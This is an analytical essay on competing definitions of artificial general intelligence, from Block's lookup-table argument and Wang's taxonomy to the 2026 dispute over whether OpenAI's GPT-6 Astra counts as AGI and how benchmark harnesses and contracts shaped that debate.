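Any definition based on ability needs some way of choosing tasks, and a different choice could change which systems qualify. Legg and Hutter include every environment a computer could simulate, but how much each one matters depends on the weights they assign. OpenAI's charter uses economic value as the criterion, so the tasks that count depend on the market. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on psychologists' research on people, so their definition may omit abilities that people lack or that human tests never needed to check.

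Human tests may also be misleading when a machine takes them. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a collection of programs for answering common IQ questions might get a respectable score and be useless at everything else. We don't worry about this with people, because someone good at such puzzles is usually good at other things too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls it an open question whether the adapted tests measure the same thing in machines as in people, and says evidence from human testing can't settle it.

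Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) try to deal with this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer proposal from Google DeepMind. They list ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and judge each by what the system can do, not how it does it. They want private test questions, so that developers can't train on them, and several kinds of task for each faculty, so that a system can't do well just because one format suits it. Their list overlaps a good deal with the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, but they don't combine the results into a single score.

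Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is very weak in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, though they acknowledge that researchers still need to show this. Even if they are right, it wouldn't follow that a system with no weak faculty could do everything. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about five challenges from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which include understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They say that failing some of these may show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all five is enough.

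A single important failure can show that a system isn't general, even if nobody agrees on a full list of tasks, but deciding that a system *is* general will always involve some judgment. The best evidence would be success at a wide variety of tasks that its developers didn't know about in advance. Similarly, the third level of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) requires success in domains that involve different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creative work.

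### Compared with which people?

"Human-level" is just as vague as "general", because people's abilities differ so much. A program that translates Portuguese into Finnish rather badly would do better than nearly everyone, since hardly anyone can do it at all, but worse than almost any professional Portuguese-Finnish translator.

Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with adults who have the skill. Todd agrees, because employers don't fill most jobs with people picked at random. Burnell and colleagues would instead use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. To match at least half of this sample in every faculty, a system would have to beat the sample's median in all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to a "well-educated adult", but explain that a score of 100 percent means mastery of everything tested, not just having a degree.

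These standards differ more than they appear to. Some, such as "Competent AGI" and the one in OpenAI's charter, compare one machine with a whole workforce. Most adults are better than the median professional at no more than a few things. If the list of tasks included law, plumbing diagrams and Finnish, an ordinary adult would fall short of "Competent AGI", and so would a perfect emulation of that adult's brain. The standard in OpenAI's charter is even harder to meet, because no individual can outperform other people at most kinds of work.

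These definitions are still appropriate for asking whether machines could replace most workers, since that question calls for a comparison with skilled workers. But it would be odd to deny that an emulated adult has human-level general intelligence, because "human-level" usually refers to ordinary adults. The sample that Burnell and colleagues propose is much better for judging whether a system is human-level in that sense. An ordinary adult could also learn many of the jobs, given enough time, so the emulation would do better under a definition that counts what a system can learn to do.

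### With what tools allowed?

How well people do also depends on their equipment and how much time they have. A commenter on Todd's article points out that a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and still more with mathematical software. The commenter thinks this dependence makes any comparison with human ability arbitrary.

Burnell and colleagues argue that people and machines should at least have the same tools and instructions. They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They concede that, awkwardly, a model then becomes more "intelligent" when its makers attach better software to it, which is a bit like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

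Giving everyone the same tools also doesn't make every test fair. If everyone can search the internet during a history quiz meant to measure memory, the quiz measures how well they search. Burnell and colleagues think researchers will have to decide test by test which tools to allow. The rules can also differ between definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticizes the psychometric definition for not specifying whether success with careful prompting is enough.

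Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about tools because they think workarounds can create an illusion of general ability. For example, a model can seem to remember a project by rereading huge amounts of text every time, but they say this takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

If they are right, a functional test can detect the problem without banning any tools. The test would give the system a project lasting several weeks, let it keep any notes, and check whether it loses track. A system that loses track has failed at something people can do. If it never does, it is hard to see why its notes should count against it, since people also rely on diaries and filing cabinets.

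## Why do some researchers say the architecture matters?

Two systems can give the same answers by very different methods, and some researchers think intelligence depends on the method as well as the answers. Some of them want a machine that works like a brain. Others only want to exclude methods they consider cheating, or to require one mechanism they think intelligence needs.

### Five ways to resemble a person

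In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) sorts definitions of AI by how a computer has to resemble a person. The computer and the person each have a sequence of inputs (*P*), internal states (*S*) and actions (*A*). In the table, C stands for the computer, H for the human, and lowercase letters for a single input or action.

| Kind of AI | What has to be similar | In symbols | Example |
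|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and actions | $P_C \approx P_H,\ S_C \approx S_H,\ A_C \approx A_H$ | A project to model the brain |
| Behaviour | Inputs and actions | $P_C \approx P_H,\ A_C \approx A_H$ | The Turing test |
| Capability | The solutions to certain problems | $p_C \approx p_H,\ a_C \approx a_H$ at some moments | An "employment test", which measures how many human jobs machines can do |
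| Function | How an action depends on an input | $a = f(p)$, with $f_C \approx f_H$ | A textbook's separate chapters on reasoning, planning and learning |
| Principle | How a whole life's actions depend on a whole life's inputs | $A = F(P)$, with $F_C \approx F_H$ | A theory of how to make the best decision from past experience |

Only the "structure" kind refers to internal states, so it is the only fully architectural one. OpenAI's charter belongs with "capability" because it is about which jobs a system can do. "Function" and "principle" are in between. A chess program meets the capability standard if it chooses the same good move as a chess player. For function, its choice must depend on the position in roughly the way the player's does, and for principle, its play must also change with experience in a similar way. Neither requires anything like neurons, but each rules out methods that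 capability allows.

Wang thinks these are different goals and that progress towards one need not be progress towards another. Even an accurate model of a brain might not behave like a person, because people's behaviour also depends on their bodies and experiences.

Wang's own "principle" definition of intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". If intelligence instead means solving problems, machines can become far more intelligent than people by solving more of them. Wang argues that a machine that follows the principles of intelligence may be more powerful than we are, but can't have a higher kind of intelligence that we could never comprehend. That may be a good reason to choose a different word for such a machine, but the word doesn't affect its ability to outwit us.

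### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known argument that the method matters is from 1981. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could pass a conversation test without any intelligence:

1. Consider every conversation that people could type in an hour. There are a huge number of them, but the number is finite, because there are only so many words and so much time.
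2. A large team of programmers works out sensible replies to everything a judge might type. To keep the replies consistent, they might always choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. They store the replies as a branching tree. It has one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on.
4. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and types out the next sentence on it.

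The machine gives a sensible answer to anything the judge says, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many courses on the philosophy of AI start from this view.

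Block argues that he is not giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He gives the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so they are really playing each other. Anyone who found this out would stop admiring Jones's chess, without changing what they meant by "intelligent".

Block's conclusion is much weaker than Searle's argument that no program is enough for understanding. Block says only that one kind of program isn't enough for intelligence. He accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. He also imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles as we do, but whose minds work quite differently. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent.

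A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. But Block points out that a question about this morning's news need not expose the machine, because an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either, and the programmers could give the machine a castaway's replies. If every reply is sensible, it is hard to see what in an hour of conversation would reveal the machine's lack of intelligence.

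Block is less convincing about another machine, which computes the path of every particle in your body and so predicts what you would type. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, because it is calculating trajectories and not doing philosophy. But the calculation includes a counterpart of everything that happens in your brain while you do philosophy, and the table has nothing like that. A functionalist could therefore agree with Block that the table isn't intelligent but still think this machine is.

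### How big would the table be?

The table would be enormous even for a short conversation. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible sequences of words, but only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those sequences are gibberish, so a fairer estimate would count only meaningful sentences. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. The tree needs only one reply to each remark, so it branches only when the judge speaks. With 50 remarks from the judge, it would have about 10^750 branches. By the judge's sixth remark, it would already need more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe.

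The computer scientist Stuart Shieber estimated in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that a machine the size of the universe could not store every possible one-minute conversation. If people speak 200 words a minute and each word carries about five bits of information, the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times with each added second. A machine with a thousand times the volume could therefore store conversations only about 0.6 seconds longer.

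Block rightly replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If someone defined a widow as a woman who wears black, an imaginary widow in a red dress would refute the definition, even if every real widow wore black. In the same way, if "intelligent" meant "able to converse sensibly", Block's machine would be intelligent by definition, even if no one could build it.

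But the size of the table matters a great deal when we judge real machines. Nobody can build a table that large, so a machine that gets through a long and unpredictable conversation must be doing something else. Shieber makes this case against Block in "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines", which he introduced in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015). Sensible conversation can therefore be good evidence of intelligence, even though Block is right that the two aren't the same thing.

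The strength of the evidence depends on the test. Block suggests that a small tree, plus some tricks for changing the subject, might do as well as most people in an ordinary test. He notes that a very simple 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist was remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations. A judge who returns to earlier topics and asks strange questions for several hours would be much harder to fool.

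One might instead add a condition to the definition, that the machine must not rely on an exponentially growing search or store of answers. Block points out that this concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside. Choi's definition is of this kind. Choi measures a system's "intelligence density" by

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\log_2 N}{C}$$

where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the length of its full description in bits. A table of single-digit multiplication has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is 6.6 / 700, or about 0.01. Larger tables have even lower densities. A short program for long multiplication can handle numbers of any length, so its density grows without limit as the numbers get longer, and Choi says that such a system "knows" multiplication.

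Choi's definition separates memorising from calculating without referring to brains, but it is sometimes too strict. Under it, a circuit that adds 64-digit binary numbers doesn't know addition, because adding longer numbers would take a bigger circuit. Choi accepts this result, but the circuit uses a general method and never looks up a sum, so it seems much more like the program than the table.

### Structural AGI and lists of required parts

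*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) defines AGI in two ways, by architecture and by function. *Structural AGI* is a system built by replicating the structure of the human brain "or discovering equivalent architectures", so that it can acquire its own knowledge and develop abilities up to the human level. *Functional AGI* only has to replicate what the brain does across a wide range of tasks, at the level of a knowledgeable person. Donoso thinks functional AGI is easier to reach.

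The words "equivalent architectures" make the first definition much less clear. If an architecture counts as equivalent whenever it lets a system reach the human level by learning on its own, then structural AGI needn't resemble a brain at all. If it has to be equivalent in some other way, Donoso needs to say which features of the brain it must match.

Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, also proposes training AI models on recordings of brain activity. Developers often train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Donoso suggests also recording the raters' brain activity, for example with electrodes on the scalp, and picking out signals of how much they value an answer. The model's reward would combine the usual score with this signal, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A second method would use brain signals recorded while people solve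 problems to help a model decide when to abandon a line of reasoning.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't test either method. Even if both worked, they would not produce a brain-modelled system, because the developers would still be training an ordinary neural network, with brain recordings as extra data. Donoso accordingly expects the method to bring models closer to functional AGI.

Another approach is to list the parts that an intelligent system must have. The "True Intelligence" framework, which first appeared in September 2025, has five parts that its proposers think researchers can assess:

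- *Embodied sensory fusion*, which combines the senses into one picture of the world, learned partly through the system's own actions.
- *Core directives*, or lasting needs that give the system its own reasons to act.
- *Dynamic schemata*, which are organised bodies of knowledge that the system can revise one piece at a time.
- *A multi-expert architecture*, in which specialised parts share information with one another.
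- *An orchestration layer*, which directs the other parts and monitors the system's own thinking.

A sixth component, interconnectedness, is supposed to emerge from the others, but the framework has no separate way to measure it. A system's level of AGI is the number of the other five components it has. The framework uses the brain as evidence about which components work well together, but doesn't require anything biological.

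The proposers gave a leading language model a level of one at most. They gave Soar and LIDA, two older systems based on theories of human thinking, a level of three each, although they say that current models are "incomparably more capable". They see this as a sign that capability and architecture no longer go together, but it looks more like a reason not to call the levels "levels of AGI". If a system with three parts can do far less than a system with one, the number of parts is a poor measure of general intelligence, though it might still help engineers find out what a system lacks.

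### Does human-like performance show human-like thinking?

A machine can match human performance without using the mechanisms people use. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance the *ascription fallacy*. The paper applies this criticism to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions by people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers have suggested that it could contribute to a unified theory of human cognition.

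Da Pelo and colleagues tested Centaur on a game that psychologists use to study how people learn. The player chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket usually goes to its own planet, but three times in ten it goes to the other planet. There, the player chooses between two aliens, who may have treasure. Each alien's chance of having treasure changes slowly during the game.

Suppose a rocket goes to a planet it doesn't usually go to, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the same rocket again, while one who thinks about the routes will switch to the other rocket because it is more likely to reach that planet. People use a mix of both strategies.

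Da Pelo and colleagues derived four requirements for a human-like mechanism from research on how people play. It must learn from each result straight away, use a model of the routes to compare choices, remember the first choice until the reward arrives, and have a limited memory, since people can keep only about three or four things in mind. Centaur met only the third requirement, which was worth a sixth of the points. It failed the others because its weights don't change while it plays, it has no explicit model of the routes, and it can look back over the whole session.

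They also gave five other language models a description of the game, without training them on people's choices. These models matched the choices about as well as Centaur had, but the comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times. In a separate test, a method that never used a model's internal states could also produce a high similarity to brain scans.

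These results support the warning about Centaur. If a model can match people's choices without training on them, a good match is weak evidence that Centaur has learned how people think. The other five systems were also language models, so the results don't show that very different mechanisms produce the same choices.

It also doesn't follow that Centaur is unintelligent. A psychologist modeling human memory should care that people forget things, but remembering too much doesn't make a machine unintelligent. Da Pelo and colleagues are mainly asking whether Centaur explains human thought. When they call language models "non-cognitive", they seem to treat human mechanisms as the only ones that count, and Block's Martians are a good counterexample.

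### Aircraft, birds and cable cars

The usual reply to people who want AI to work like a brain is that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Wang says that "to fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both reasonable goals for an engineer, but that someone who confused them would reject many good designs for being unlike birds. Da Pelo and colleagues use the same comparison, which they credit to Russell and Norvig, to argue instead that building an aeroplane doesn't explain how birds fly. Both points are correct, because whether a machine has to be like a brain depends on whether one wants to build something intelligent or to understand people.

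But the comparison doesn't show that the mechanism is irrelevant. Aeroplanes and birds are built differently, but both stay up because air moving past their wings produces lift. A cable car also carries people through the air, but only where someone has already put up a cable. Block's machine is similarly limited to conversations its programmers have already worked out. So one can reasonably require a general mechanism without requiring a brain-like structure.

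Continual learning, the ability to keep learning throughout a system's life, is one such mechanism. De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, consider it essential for AGI. They define an architecture as a blueprint that specifies a system's parts and how they connect, but leaves open the methods used inside each part. They compare it to a car assembly line, where the wheels have to go on before anyone tightens the bolts, but either a worker or a robot can tighten them.

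Engineers could similarly build continual learning in many ways. A system might adjust its weights after every experience, retrain itself overnight on the day's events, or write notes and consult them later. Adjusting the weights after every experience is probably closest to what a brain does, but all three methods could let a system learn a new job and get better at it over the following days.

A definition that requires only that improvement is functional, because anyone can test for it from outside. One that requires the weights to change is architectural, and would exclude a system that learned just as well from its notes. Critics of language models often say that AGI "needs continual learning" without saying which they mean. The functional definition seems better because, as with tests of memory, a system shouldn't be penalized for using notes that work.

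### When internal structure predicts behaviour

Even someone who defines intelligence purely by what a system can do has a reason to examine how it works, because nobody can test everything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives an example. A multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. If we tested the table and a calculator only on numbers up to 12, they would get identical scores, but someone who knew how each worked could predict that the table would fail on 13 × 12.

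Tests can provide some of the same information if they include questions the system hasn't met before. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends behavioural tests as evidence about internal processes, but warns that some of them wouldn't expose a lookup table. In a false-belief task, for example, the test-taker has to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge. A lookup table could already contain the right answer. Changing the details in ways nobody could have prepared for makes it much less likely that a correct answer came from a table.

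Researchers can also examine a model directly. Some critics think language models are close to real versions of Block's machine and rely on superficial statistics about which words go together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that studies of the models' internal computations have made this view "increasingly untenable". Such findings matter because a model that has learned a general method should handle many new cases, while one that relies on shallow patterns may fail when those patterns change.

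The better we understand a system's structure, the more we can predict from it. An engineer who understands lift can predict how a new wing will behave at an untested speed. We can predict far less from knowing only that a system is a neural network, because the same kind of network can memorise answers or learn a rule. Knowing which method the network uses for a particular task is more useful, and we can check this by changing the relevant part of the network and seeing whether its answers change as expected.

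Similarity to a brain can also be useful evidence of how a system will behave in untested situations, even though intelligence doesn't require it. Suppose a faithful emulation of an accountant and a designed AI get the same marks in every test, none of which involves a bribe. If a client then offers one, we could predict the emulation's response from what we know about the accountant, but equal marks wouldn't justify the same prediction about the designed AI.

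## Has AGI arrived, and what has depended on the answer?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model, and he ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" and mentioned how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train the model.

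Neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "blurry" and said that he and his colleagues had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but he now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He cared whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and considered it a detail whether the system kept its memories in its weights or in written notes. This is a functional definition, but it doesn't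 specify how much learning is enough.

Huang and Nvidia had previously defined AGI as a system that scores in the top tier on professional exams across a range of fields, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that in March 2026 Huang said AGI "has already been achieved" by a different test, whether AI could build a billion-dollar business. In September he didn't say which standard Astra had met, but by the one he accepted in March, AGI had already been achieved six months earlier.

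### The tests Astra took, and the ones it didn't

The AGI Society collected the tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the years and looked for evidence about Astra on each.

| Evidence about Astra | Tests |
|---|---|
| Results near the top of the scale | FrontierMath Tier 4, expert-level mathematics (97.6%); ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar puzzle games (62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up) |
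| Results well below the top | OSWorld 2.0, operating a computer (72.6%); Agents' Last Exam, realistic office tasks (59.3%); Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (57.2%); AutomationBench, business workflows with many steps (41.4%) |
| Evidence only from earlier GPT models | Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't account for |

Most of these scores are hard to read as a pass or a fail, because nobody agrees on what percentage a general intelligence should get on AutomationBench. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did set a pass mark. They proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

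Other tests in the collection need a body. In the Wozniak coffee test, a robot has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and none of the scores above measures whether Astra could control a robot well enough to do it. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the AGI Society found no comparable tests for some abilities and concluded that the published evidence did not yet show Astra to be an AGI. The article rightly adds that the absence of a test for an ability does not show that Astra lacks it.

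The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the achievements of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check, so the proof is better evidence about OpenAI's research than about Astra.

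### 62.7% or 99.9%?

The difference between Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the *harness*, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported results with two of them:

- The *standard harness* is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. Astra's best score was 62.7%.
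- The *provider adapter* uses OpenAI's own features. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long. Astra's best score was 99.9%.

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none, far more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

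Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and the 62.7% Astra scored on that harness. That is still a very large improvement.

TNW also objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because most customers use an assembled system too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as closed to rival developers, but TNW notes that it relies on documented features that any developer can use. OpenAI had already used the same two settings in ChatGPT. The higher score therefore better reflects what most customers are buying.

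ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That seems a little harsh, because a person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her notes would probably play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that she lacked general intelligence. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter is better for comparing a model with people, since people remember their earlier reasoning.

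Even the lower score may be better than an average person's. ARC-AGI-3 scores measure how few moves a player needs relative to a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The comparison is rough because ARC Prize's 62.7% comes from a different, partly private set. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient for longer.

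The people in that comparison had no software to help them. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run code, and it built a small library of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with the results of its human tests.

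None of this shows that Astra is an AGI as ARC Prize defines it, which is a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most human work. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra one. ARC Prize's *Results* suggests that this was wise, because its leaderboard shows that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97% by late November. If a high score were enough, at least three companies would have built an AGI.

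### The definitions behind the verdicts

People who reached different verdicts on AGI in 2026 mostly agreed about what the models could do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. On this view, a general system counts as AGI even if it does most things poorly. He argues that predicting the next word of any text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language can go on to almost anything else. People can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess, but he says language models have no such division between language and reasoning.

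Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. It would be more compact than we are and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. Like Chollet, Bach cares about how efficiently a system learns, but he sets the threshold far above the human level, close to superintelligence.

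Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is a poor reason to deny that Astra has reached the human level, since hardly anyone can do things that Goertzel can't. The second is a better reason, if creativity is part of general intelligence and Astra really lacks it.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, used the most demanding human standard, that a machine must match *all* human cognitive abilities. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he was confident that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He is probably right, but a single such failure would not worry Agüera y Arcas.

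The consultancy Forrester, unusually, had published its criteria a year earlier, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and predicted that AGI would arrive in four stages. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges that Astra has reached the first stage. Astra builds tools, learns within a session but forgets afterwards, and collaborates unreliably.

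Forrester deserves credit for committing itself in advance. But its first stage requires a system only to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd standard for general intelligence.

### The claim in *Nature*

A similar argument had taken place in February 2026, before Astra was publicly known. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that "by reasonable standards" we already have artificial systems that are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). According to the philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), they argue that Turing would have been satisfied, because AI can do many of the clever things people do and the best systems aren't confined to one kind of problem. Their definition is therefore functional, and requires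 about the breadth and ability of a person.

*Turing cycles* objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing. A ten-year-old has general intelligence if anyone does, but a machine with exactly her abilities would not outperform people at most economically valuable work, which OpenAI's charter requires of AGI. So Chen and colleagues might be right about general intelligence and still not have shown that AGI had arrived in the sense that investors or governments care about.

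Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the *Nature* argument depends on redefining what AGI has historically meant. The charge has some merit, since Gubrud's 1997 definition required a system that could replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation, and the models of early 2026 couldn't do that. But Goertzel's circle used the term more loosely, so AGI has no single historical meaning to depart from.

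Marcus also argues that success at individual, often familiar tasks isn't the same as intelligence. If he means the tests are too narrow, Chen and colleagues could answer with more varied ones. But if he means that no amount of success would be enough, because the models only approximate intelligence statistically, he is using a different definition from theirs, and further test results can't settle the matter.

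Some critics also object to judging both people and language models by their outputs alone, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting text, whereas nobody designed the human mind. This difference matters little here, since engineers still can't explain most of what happens inside the models.

### A contract that depended on the word

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have had large financial consequences. OpenAI used to state on its website that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, as defined in its charter, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, and the board's decision could have denied it access to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

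The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profits, but a narrow system that was extremely good at placing advertisements might meet this definition, while a highly capable general system might not if competitors sold something similar very cheaply.

In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Two things depended on the panel:

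- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models made after AGI, so they no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived. The announcement moved the final decision about AGI from OpenAI's board to a panel of experts, but it didn't give the panel a definition. The experts would have had to choose between definitions as different as Agüera y Arcas's and Bach's, with both companies' money at stake.

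On 27 April 2026 the companies amended their agreement so that OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". As a result, no payment changed when Brockman welcomed the AGI era four months later. When asked at the briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by the technology writer Siegler.

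OpenAI's executives may have spoken more freely about AGI once the word had no legal consequences. The dates also fit a more cynical explanation, that OpenAI waited to announce AGI until the announcement was worthless, but the old terms had given it a reason to announce early, since verification would have ended the payments. Information Age reports that Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

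On 29 September 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for AI in general. The term has no capability threshold, so taken literally it includes spam filters. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. The new name will therefore confuse readers of government documents, but it shouldn't change which systems the law covers.

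### Fixing the definition first

In June 2026, between the contract's amendment and Astra's release, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* set out a procedure for judging claims that AGI has arrived. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, thinks more evidence about what the models can do won't end the argument, because people disagree about what would count as achieving AGI.

Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an *essentially contested concept*. Competent people dispute the proper use of such a concept endlessly, without any of them being confused, because it both describes and evaluates. For example, two critics can know everything about how a sculptor made a pile of bricks and still disagree about whether it is art, since calling it art is partly saying that it deserves a certain kind of attention. Calling something intelligent likewise both describes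 and praises it.

The comparison is only partial. Gallie thought rival users of such a concept look back to a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether people who argue about AGI have one. Some of the argument also looks like plain ambiguity. If Agüera y Arcas and Bach used two different words, they might have little left to disagree about. But Gallie's idea helps explain why people don't just adopt two words, since achieving "AGI" carries a prestige they don't want to give up.

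Under the proposed procedure, someone who wants to use a definition of AGI for a public purpose would do three things:

1. Identify what the definition counts as an achievement, along with details that its supporters often leave out, such as which people the machine must match and at which tasks.
2. Score the definition on five criteria for how suitable it is for public decisions.
3. Check who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it.

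Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to a simplified claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025. The table lists each verdict and what Astra's results seem to add to it.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim | What Astra adds |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI | Higher scores on many tests |
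| Place on a scale of capabilities | Not AGI | Unclear, without a standard set of tests |
| Profile of human mental abilities | Not AGI | Apparently no official score |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not AGI | Better than the human baseline, but only in closed games |
| Replacing human labour | Undecided | No direct evidence; a lower ranking than Sol on a test of workplace tasks |

A sixth position is that the term isn't fit for yes-or-no verdicts, so people who hold it decline to give one. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made a similar point about Astra, telling Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge it against.

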